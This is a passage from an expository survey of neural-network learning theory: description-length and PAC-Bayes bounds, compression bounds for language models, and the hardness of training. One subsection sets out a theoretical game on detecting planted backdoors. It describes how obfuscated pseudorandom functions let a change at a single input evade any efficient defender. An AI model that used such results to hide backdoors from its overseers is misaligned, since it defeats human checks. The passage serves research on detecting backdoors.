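To guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points with 60,000 examples, the description can be no longer than about 430 bits, a tenth of the previous length.

Unlike a VC bound, these formulas can give different results for true and random labels. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of 60,000 distinct images. Fewer than 2^59,980 functions have descriptions shorter than 59,980 bits, and each fits the labels with probability 2^(−60,000), so the chance that any of them fits is below one in a million. A network that fits these labels therefore almost certainly has a description of at least 59,980 bits, which makes its error bound about 69 percent, higher than the 50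 percent error expected from guessing.

### Equal weight settings, unequal functions

The prior can also come from the network itself. If we draw every weight independently and uniformly from its allowed values, P(h) is the probability that the resulting network computes h. This probability can differ greatly between functions, as in the tiny networks that Szymanski and colleagues enumerated. For the network with four hidden units in one layer, counting the ways the units cancel shows that 676 of the 4,096 weight settings produce the constant 0 on the tested interval and only one produces 4(1 + x).

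*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) explains the effect with a simpler model. Suppose every string of C bits describes a function, but only the part up to the first end marker matters. If a function has a 20-bit description, including the marker, the other C − 20 bits can be anything. A random string therefore describes this function with probability at least 2^(−20), no matter how large C is. Functions with short descriptions lose this advantage if every string describes a different function, because all functions are then equally likely.

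The same distinction came up in an online debate among AI safety researchers about an argument that counts the functions that fit the training data. People on both sides agreed that counting functions is the wrong approach, because it predicts overfitting. For any unseen input, exactly half of all possible functions that fit the data give the label 1, so a typical one does no better than guessing on unseen inputs. One participant wanted to count weight settings instead, but thought that nobody understands them well enough yet. Another objected to treating any set of possibilities as equally likely, and preferred the distribution used to initialize the weights. That distribution is more realistic for an untrained network, but it doesn't determine which networks training will reach.

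### Learning by guessing

Buzaglo and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random, without any training, until the network fits all the training data. They call this network the student and assume that some narrower network, the teacher, generates the labels. The procedure requires no knowledge of the teacher.

Let p be the probability that a random student gives the same labels as the teacher on all inputs. If p is below 1/2 and δ is below 1/5, then

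(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for the learner's network to have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is because the learner could draw the whole sequence of random networks before seeing any data. A network equivalent to the teacher probably appears within a small multiple of 1/p draws. It fits any training set, so the learner stops there or earlier. The learner therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p functions that doesn't depend on the data, and the finite-class formula gives a sample size of about ln(1/p)/ε. The Occam bound alone wouldn't give this result, because the network the learner finds may have a much lower prior probability than the teacher.

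Theorem 4.3 of Buzaglo and colleagues gives an upper bound on ln(1/p). The student and teacher have the same depth, and their weights come from the same 2^B values, which must include 0. The activation function must output 0 at 0, as a ReLU does. Let kᵢ be the number of student units in layer i and tᵢ the number of teacher units, with k₀ = t₀ for the inputs. Then

log₂(1/p) ≤ B · Σ tᵢ(kᵢ₋₁ + 1), where i runs from 1 to L.

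For the proof, we choose tᵢ units in each layer of the student to copy the teacher. These units get the teacher's biases, the teacher's weights on the connections between them, and weights of 0 from all other units, which fixes kᵢ₋₁ + 1 parameters per copied unit. The remaining units can't influence the output, so their incoming weights and biases can take any values. Each fixed parameter has the right value with probability 2^(−B), and multiplying these probabilities gives the bound.

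This bound still grows with the width of the student, because every copied unit has to ignore all the extra ones. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce the cost by giving each unit a scale parameter that multiplies its weighted sum, similar to the normalization used in many practical networks. If an extra unit has scale 0 and bias 0, it outputs 0, so the weights leading out of it no longer matter. Two parameters are then enough to switch off a unit, and the bound becomes

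log₂(1/p) ≤ B · Σ (tᵢtᵢ₋₁ + 2kᵢ).

### A teacher with ten units per layer

Suppose a 784-10-10-1 network generates the labels and the student is the 784-512-512-1 network with 8-bit weights. The plain version of the theorem fixes 10 · 785 + 10 · 513 + 513 = 13,493 parameters. With scale parameters, the total is (7,840 + 1,024) + (100 + 1,024) + (10 + 2) = 10,000. The table gives the resulting sample sizes for ε = δ = 0.05.

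| Learner | Parameters counted | Bits | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any student that fits the data | 665,089 | 5,320,712 | 74 million |
| Random student that fits | 13,493 | 107,944 | 1.5 million |
| Random student with scale parameters that fits | 10,000 | 80,000 | 1.1 million |
| Any network of the teacher's size that fits | 7,971 | 63,768 | 0.9 million |

Random guessing needs about 50 times fewer examples than the plain count, and close to the number we would need if we knew the teacher's size in advance. But 1.5 million examples is still 25 times the size of MNIST. With 60,000 examples, the theorem covers teachers of up to about 4,300 bits, or 2,156 parameters of 2 bits each. A teacher with one unit in each hidden layer takes 1,811 parameters, and adding any unit exceeds the limit. The one-unit teacher can do no more than a linear threshold, because everything it computes depends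 on a single weighted sum of the pixels.

Convolutional networks do better, because each unit has far fewer incoming weights. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small a teacher with 2-bit weights would have to be for their formula to match the test error of standard networks on ImageNet. For ResNet18, with an error of about 30 percent, the teacher could have about 241,000 parameters and an eighth of the usual number of channels per layer. For ResNet50, with an error of 25 percent, it could have about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether teachers this small exist. Even if they do, ordinary training might not find them.

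### From random networks to trained ones

The theorem assumes that the teacher gets every label right, but no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. Buzaglo and colleagues extend the result to imperfect teachers, but the 1/ε in the bound becomes 1/ε². A narrow first layer also restricts what a fully connected network can compute. The ten-unit teacher, for example, can use only ten weighted sums of the 784 pixels.

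Buzaglo and colleagues also give a version of the guarantee for weights that are exact real numbers. It covers networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope instead of zero slope on the negative side. This version depends on a margin instead of the number of bits. The margin measures how far the data stay from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch slope. On Gaussian data, the measured margin was close to the limit of numerical precision, so this version was no better than the one for stored weights.

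Nobody could run the learner on a problem of realistic size, since the theorem allows for around 2^107,944 draws in the example above. Buzaglo and colleagues cite experiments by Ping-yeh Chiang and coauthors in which guessing generalized about as well as stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. Those experiments used at most a few dozen training examples, because larger sets made the search too slow.

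Another result is that, with 2 million examples in the plain version of the ten-unit case, weight settings with error above 5 percent almost certainly make up less than one part in 10^1,800 of all the settings that fit the data. Gradient descent would have to be strongly biased toward such settings to end up with one. This makes bad generalization seem unlikely but doesn't prove that it is, because gradient descent doesn't sample uniformly, and the settings it can reach may themselves be a tiny share of the total.

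*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses the volume of matching weight settings to bound a learner's loss, without assuming that inputs come from a fixed distribution. The learner starts with a uniform prior over real-valued weights, updates it by Bayes' rule after each example, and averages the predictions of all settings. For any setting w* and tolerance ε, the learner's total loss over N examples exceeds that of w* by at most log₂(1/v) + Nε bits, where v is the fraction of the prior volume occupied by settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input.

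Because inputs can come from anywhere, the bound also covers a learner trained on outdoor photographs and then tested on indoor ones. But it limits only the total loss, so much of the excess could still occur after the change. The volume v may also be very small, since the predictions must match on all possible inputs. Bushnaq conjectures a close link between a uniform prior over weights and a prior that favors short computer programs, but doubts that it holds for every architecture.

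### Bounds for compressed networks

For a trained network, researchers can compute a guarantee by finding a short description of it. PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this from a single function to a distribution Q over functions. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior P. If Q is the prior restricted to networks that fit the data, the divergence is ln(1/q), where q is the probability that a network drawn from the prior fits the data. Spreading Q over many networks that fit the data can therefore give a better bound than choosing one.

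Compression often changes the network, and the guarantee then applies to the compressed version. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extend it to the original network. The original can make a mistake only where the compressed network makes one or where the two disagree. Its true error is therefore at most the compressed network's true error plus the rate of disagreement, which they estimate on extra unlabeled images.

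Language models need a different measure of error, the number of bits needed to encode each token (a word or part of a word). Lower is better, and guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 15.62 bits per token. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first guarantees for language models below this level. The table compares its result for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with those of Bazinet and colleagues for image classifiers.

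| Network | Bound, compressed | Measured, compressed | Measured, original | Bound, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 2.45% | 0.89% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 20.15% | 14.95% | 5.84% | 35.06% |
| GPT-2 small, bits per token | 12.12 | 10.53 | 4.35 | 70.76 (useless) |

The descriptions of the two image networks take only about 0.04 and 0.03 kilobytes, or roughly 320 and 240 bits, because they cover only a small adjustment to a network that was already trained. Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on part of the data, 20 percent for MNIST and 50 percent for CIFAR10, and then trained the adjustment on the rest. The bound is still valid because it uses only data that the starting network hasn't seen. But on CIFAR10 the adjustment barely improved the network, if at all. Most of what the network had learned was already in the starting network,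 which adds nothing to the bound.

Lotfi and colleagues instead started from random weights. They trained a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection turns into changes to those weights. Anyone who knows the starting weights can rebuild the network from this list. They also mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, because otherwise the loss on a single token could be unbounded.

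This compression makes the model much worse. A loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and 10.53 bits to choosing among about 1,500. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. Its guarantee shows that some network of this architecture has learned regularities that carry over to new documents, but it doesn't extend to the ordinary GPT-2, whose own bound is far worse than guessing.

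### When counting bits is enough for language models

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for models much closer to the ones people use. Lotfi and colleagues had treated each document as one example, and a language model has far more parameters than training documents. Finzi and colleagues treat each token as an example, and the most efficient use of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

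The measure of complexity is the number of stored bits per token, times ln 2. At 3 bits per weight, it is about 0.1. The gap is this measure times ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, plus smaller terms for the spread of the losses, the mixing with uniform guesses and the damage from rounding the weights. In a typical case, the total gap is about 1.8 nats per token, or 2.6 bits. The guarantee is informative because the training loss is around 2 nats, and adding the gap still gives a loss well below the 11 or so from uniform guessing.

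The bound WB works here because there are more than six tokens for every stored bit. The uniform count fails for the MNIST network because that network has far more bits than there are images. Even here, at 32 bits per weight the main term alone would exceed the loss of guessing. Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of openly available models, with weights rounded to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it couldn't be rounded successfully.

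The guarantee covers the rounded model with its predictions mixed with uniform guesses. It compares the loss on the actual next tokens with the expected loss if each next token were redrawn given the same preceding training text, which is narrower than performance on new documents. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that how this relates to generalizing to whole new texts needs more study.

Rounding the weights can compress a network only so far, because the number of bits needed grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead compresses a network by describing its training process. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model selects among them so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution. The description contains only the index numbers of the chosen candidates.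 Anyone with the student's starting weights and random seed can replay the training from these numbers, without the teacher.

If the two models already agree, almost any candidate will do, and its number takes few bits. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the whole description takes close to 1 bit per parameter. The resulting bound is tighter than the one from 4-bit rounding, even if the rounding is assumed to do no damage to the model. It also improves with model size, because the description grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

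Qiu and colleagues compute the length of the description without producing it, because searching for suitable candidates could take far too long. The guarantee applies to the student, a separate network that closely imitates the teacher. Training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens lengthens the description faster than it reduces the training loss, so the best bound comes after about one pass through the data.

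### Does a short description explain generalization?

Held-out data is enough to measure how good a network is. With 10,000 test images, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error with 95 percent confidence, whatever the size of the network. The best guarantees in the experiments of Bazinet and colleagues, 1.79 percent for MNIST and 17.36 percent for CIFAR10, also came from a method that works like a held-out test. But such a test does not explain the result. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) points out that a 1,000-bit and a 1,000,000-bit adapter get the same guarantee if they make the same number of held-out errors.

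Wilson argues that description length explains why deep networks generalize, and that deep learning never required a new theory of generalization. On this view, a good learner can represent almost any function but favors simple ones that fit the data, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. A high-degree polynomial behaves this way if training penalizes the coefficients of higher-degree terms more heavily. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but can still fit pure noise. Wilson also cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters.

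Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiments that nobody had found a precise sense in which such large networks are simple. Wilson is right that description length provides one, and that it distinguishes networks trained on true labels from networks that fit noise. Description length is also consistent with the result of Gastpar and colleagues that no estimate can be accurate for all learning methods and distributions when data are scarce. The Occam bound is always valid but informative only when the learned function has a short description.

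The objection is that these results either assume a bias toward simple functions or measure it after training. Buzaglo and colleagues assume a narrow teacher, and the compression bounds start from a network that has already turned out to be compressible. Neither approach derives the bias from the architecture, the training method and the data. Finzi and colleagues accept that this objection applies to their own work. They estimate from the training curve how much information a model has absorbed, but can't explain why the amount is so low.

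The guarantees remain valid despite the objection, but they leave open why training finds functions with short descriptions, and without an answer to that they don't fully explain why networks generalize. Even with an answer, an error bound of 35 percent leaves much of the performance unexplained when the measured error is 6 percent.

Wilson, like Skalse, argues that simple solutions take up most of the weight space, and adds that this advantage grows with the number of parameters. The success of random guessing on small data sets supports this, as do experiments in which gradient descent on the full data set worked nearly as well as the usual method with random batches. But Wilson says we don't yet know why larger models seem more biased toward compressible functions. Qiu and colleagues measured the effect directly and found that the description became shorter when they increased the number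 of parameters about a hundredfold at the same loss. They attribute part of this to the extra computation used to reconstruct larger networks from their descriptions, and suggest that more computation might make smaller models more compressible too.

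## When the data suffice but training is computationally hard

A function with a short description needs few examples, but this doesn't provide a way to find it. A class is statistically learnable if a moderate number of examples is enough to single out a good function. It is computationally learnable if an algorithm can also find one in reasonable time, which usually means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially in the number of inputs, the size of the network and 1/ε.

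The finite-class formula bounds the number of examples needed to train any stored network. If the number of weights W and the bits per weight B grow polynomially with the number of inputs, so does the number of examples needed. But the learner still has to find a function that fits the examples, and the only method that always works is to try all 2^(WB) settings of the weights, which is 2^800 settings for a network with just 100 weights of 8 bits each.

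### Short keys that nobody can find

*Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) begins with a remark by Alan Turing about a small program on a Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-figure number, the program returned another, and Turing wrote, "I would defy anyone to learn from these replies sufficient about the programme" to predict new ones. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali made the idea precise in 1984.

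A pseudorandom family contains one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the function from one whose values were set by coin tosses, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Nobody has proved that such families exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

Suppose the key has 128 bits and each output is a single bit. There are at most 2^128 functions, so the VC dimension is at most 128, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the finite-class formula requires only 1,835 examples. But trying every key at a billion billion keys per second would take about 11 trillion years.

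An efficient learner can't do much better than guessing. Suppose one could predict the label of a new random input 60 percent of the time. We could then train it on an unknown function's answers and test it on new inputs. If the answers were coin tosses, it would be right only half the time, so we could tell from its success rate whether they were, which the definition rules out. The argument applies whatever kind of function the learner outputs, so a larger network doesn't help either.

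Small ReLU networks can compute pseudorandom functions. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, point to pseudorandom functions that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, need only four layers of threshold gates, which ReLUs can imitate. The resulting network has polynomial size, and the function's key is a very short description of it. No efficient training method can find that description, so the existence of a short description can't fully explain why training works.

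### Fitting the weights

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that fitting a network with only three units can be hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states the theorem for two hidden threshold units and one output unit. Deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given list of labeled binary inputs is NP-complete. Proposed weights are easy to check, but an efficient way to find them would also solve many other problems that most experts believe have no efficient solution.

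With 100 inputs, this network has 205 parameters, and Baum and Haussler's bound puts its VC dimension below 1,242, so the difficulty isn't a lack of data. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) reports that the problem remains NP-hard even if such a network produced the labels.

The theorem applies only to a learner that must use this particular network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that finding a function of a required form can be hard even when a learner could predict well with a function of another form. If certain lattice problems are hard, allowing other forms does not help with some larger threshold networks. In that case, no efficient learner can predict the intersection of n^c half-spaces in n dimensions, for any constant c > 0, whatever form its output takes.

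Exact fitting can be even harder with real-valued labels. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, study ReLU networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs. They prove that deciding whether some weights fit the data exactly is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. Most experts think ∃ℝ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

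The proof encodes equations as data points. One group of points fixes the network's output everywhere except for the slope of one piece, which serves as an unknown. Where several such pieces overlap, another data point can force an equation like X + Y = Z. The two outputs share the same hidden units and therefore the same kinks, so data points can also force X·Y = 1.

If we require X + X = Y and X·Y = 1, then 2X² = 1, so a slope has to be 1/√2. Slopes are sums of products of weights, so at least one weight must be irrational, even though all the data are rational. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) likewise traces this kind of hardness to the multiplication of weights by signals inside the network.

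Data that real weights fit exactly may have no exact fit with B-bit weights for any B. Classification doesn't have this problem. If a network labels every training point correctly, we can lower its output bias slightly so that no output on these points is exactly zero. Small enough changes to the weights then leave the labels unchanged, so weights with finitely many bits also fit, although they may need many.

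Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, study training when the weights may have only polynomially many bits. For deep ReLU networks, the problem is then NP-complete instead of ∃ℝ-complete. A proposed set of weights is easy to check because the numbers inside the network stay short. Multiplying by a B-bit weight adds only about B digits in each layer. If the activation function were z², the number of digits could double in each layer, growing about a billionfold in 30 layers. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that training deep networks with polynomial activations is probably not in NP. Limiting the precision makes the ReLU problem easier in theory, but no efficient method is known for the worst case.

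### Gaussian inputs

These results allow an adversary to choose the inputs. Chen and colleagues show that even a simple, smooth input distribution may not make training easy. If a problem called Learning with Rounding is hard enough, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all ReLU networks with two hidden layers to small error, even when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers and the labels have no noise.

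In that problem, the secret is a list w of n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. Each example consists of a random list x of the same kind and a label, which is the remainder of w·x after division by q, rounded to a coarser scale. Without the rounding, the examples would be linear equations that are easy to solve. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the labels, because w·x is a whole number below q²n and a function with about q²n bends can give each possible value the right label.

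The next step is to turn these inputs into Gaussian ones. In the simplest case, the inputs are bits. For an example with bits 1, 0, 1 and label y, the learner draws a positive Gaussian number for each 1 and a negative one for each 0, such as 0.8, −1.3 and 0.4. A network can recover the bits with a steep ramp that fails only for numbers very close to zero. Another part of the network computes a penalty that is usually 0 but is at least 1 whenever the ramp fails. The network outputs σ(y − penalty).

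The learner can work out this output from y and the Gaussian numbers without knowing the secret, so it can create its own Gaussian training data. An algorithm that learns the Gaussian network would therefore also learn the original function. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi invented this method, which adds two hidden layers. Chen and colleagues found a version that adds only one.

Chen and colleagues also prove, without a cryptographic assumption, that learners using statistical queries need either more than polynomially many queries or extremely accurate answers. Such a learner has no access to individual examples. It chooses a quantity, such as whether the label is 1 and the third input is positive, and receives the average over the distribution with an error of up to τ. Most methods with proven guarantees work this way, including noisy gradient descent.

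One proof uses parity functions on d bits, each of which outputs 1 if the number of ones in some hidden subset of the bits is odd. There are 2^d of these functions, and their VC dimension is d. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averages give very little information about which one is correct, and finding it takes on the order of 2^d·τ² queries. The problem is easy with individual examples, because each is a linear equation modulo 2. A lower bound for statistical queries therefore doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm, so the result based on Learning with Rounding is stronger evidence of hardness.

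For one hidden layer, the difficulty of training depends on the output weights. In *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for learning sums β₁σ(w₁·x) + … + β_kσ(w_k·x) with positive coefficients. Zheng (2026) reached a similar result in the same month in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that learning is hard for networks that also have negative coefficients and biases, when the labels have a little Gaussian noise.

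| Networks with Gaussian inputs | Can an efficient algorithm learn them? |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, positive output weights, no biases | Yes, since October 2026 |
| One hidden layer, any output weights, no biases, exact labels | Unknown |
| One hidden layer, any output weights, biases, slightly noisy labels | No, if a lattice problem is hard |
| Two hidden layers, exact labels | No, if Learning with Rounding is hard |

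The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses the identity σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. After subtracting a linear function, which the learner can estimate from averages, only a sum of absolute values remains. Further averages give an estimate of the matrix

Σ βᵢ (wᵢ·u)^(2p) wᵢwᵢᵀ

for a random direction u. Suppose |wᵢ·u| is twice as large for one hidden vector as for any other. With p = 10 and equal coefficients, that vector counts about a million times as much as each of the others, so the matrix's leading eigenvector points almost along it. Many random directions give rough estimates of all the important vectors, which the algorithm then refines, discarding the false candidates. Known lower bounds rule out a direct extension to negative coefficients.

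### Precision during training

The precision of the gradient also affects what training can find, separately from the number of bits per finished weight. Stochastic gradient descent averages the gradient over a batch of b examples, and the hardware rounds the result. Abbe and colleagues limit each entry of the gradient to values between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ.

If the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ satisfy bρ < 1/8, gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any learning algorithm that uses examples, with polynomial overhead. The average of a yes-or-no quantity over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so a precise enough estimate determines the exact count. Such counts are enough to reconstruct single examples. The procedure counts how many examples in a batch start with a 1 and sets the first bit to 1 with probability equal to that fraction. It extends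 the string bit by bit with new batches until only one example in a batch matches, then reads the rest of that example. The network can then learn a parity by running Gaussian elimination on the recovered examples.

Suppose gradient descent uses batches of b examples and rounds gradients to precision ρ. If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp), where T is the number of steps and p is the number of parameters, gradient descent can do no more than a learner that uses statistical queries. The average gradient over a batch this large is close to the average over the whole distribution, and rounding hides the remaining difference.

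With batches of 512, imitating any algorithm requires ρ to be below 1/4,096, or 13 binary digits. With 8 digits, bρ is 2 and bρ² is 1/128. This precision is too coarse for the first theorem and, unless the constant is tiny, too fine for the second, so the theorems may well not cover such settings.

The positive result also requires a specially designed network with the algorithm it imitates built in. An ordinary ReLU network with about d hidden units has enough capacity to compute the parity of d bits, but Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent with small perturbations fails to learn it in networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem covers every parity above a minimum size, whereas the older bounds show only that each algorithm fails on some parity.

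### Detecting a planted change

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, find a similar gap between data and computation in a game about tampering. An attacker chooses a distribution and a function f from a class. After seeing a random input x*, the attacker produces another function f* from the class that gives x* the opposite label but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, can inspect the function's full description, and has to decide which pair it received.

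With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or 1/2 if that is larger, where d is the VC dimension. The defender repeatedly learns from about 1/(5ε) examples labeled by the given function, few enough that most samples miss the altered inputs. If most of the resulting predictions for the given input disagree with the function's label, the defender reports tampering. This works when 1/ε is much larger than d. If ε is about 1/d, the attacker can use d shattered points and change the label of one. The defender cannot detect this because every labeling of these points is possible.

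For the 784-512-512-1 network, d is at most about 21.3 million with 32-bit weights and at least 200,704 if the weights are precise enough. So, ignoring constants, the defender can detect any change that affects far fewer than one in 21 million inputs, but for some distributions the attacker can hide a change that affects one in 200,000.

A defender limited to polynomial time can fail even if the attacker changes the label of only one of the 2^n possible inputs, x*. The proof combines pseudorandom functions with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The altered version contains a key that computes the function everywhere except at x*, along with the wrong label for x*. The defender can read the whole program but can't tell whether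 that label is right.

This theorem concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Their VC dimension is also polynomial, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. ReLU networks can simulate such circuits gate by gate, so efficient detection also fails for sufficiently deep ReLU networks.

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class, efficient detection is possible too, but detection can be easier than learning. A decision tree tests one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with a label. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k). If two trees disagree on x*, they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If the change affects at most 2^(−60) of inputs, at least one of these leaves must have a depth of 30 or more. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep, so the defender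 only has to check the depth of the leaf that x* reaches.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for learning such trees from uniformly random examples. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) has since used a strong cryptographic assumption to derive hardness results for learning decision trees.

### Why training often works anyway

A hardness theorem shows that every efficient algorithm fails on some problems in a class, but those may not be problems anyone wants to solve. Blum and Rivest's theorem, for example, concerns networks with barely enough units to fit the data. Bertschinger and colleagues note that an exact fit always exists if there are more hidden units than data points and no contradictory labels. For one output, the simple memorizing network gives such a fit with little computation, and in the random-label experiments,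 ordinary training of large networks found one too.

But fitting the training data doesn't guarantee good predictions. A large network could also fit 1,835 outputs of a pseudorandom function, yet it would do no better than guessing on new inputs. Good predictions therefore depend on the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point about the cryptographic results, which show that networks can encode hard problems if we assume nothing about the data. Photographs and their labels don't come from a process designed to hide a key. But the theorem for two hidden layers shows that simple inputs aren't enough, so the rule that produces the labels must also be one that training can find.

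*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) concludes that if gradient descent can learn a class under every input distribution, then a much simpler method can also learn it, in an average-case sense. That method fixes a set of random functions of the input and trains only the weights that combine them. Any large advantage of training the hidden layers over this method must therefore depend on the distribution of the data.
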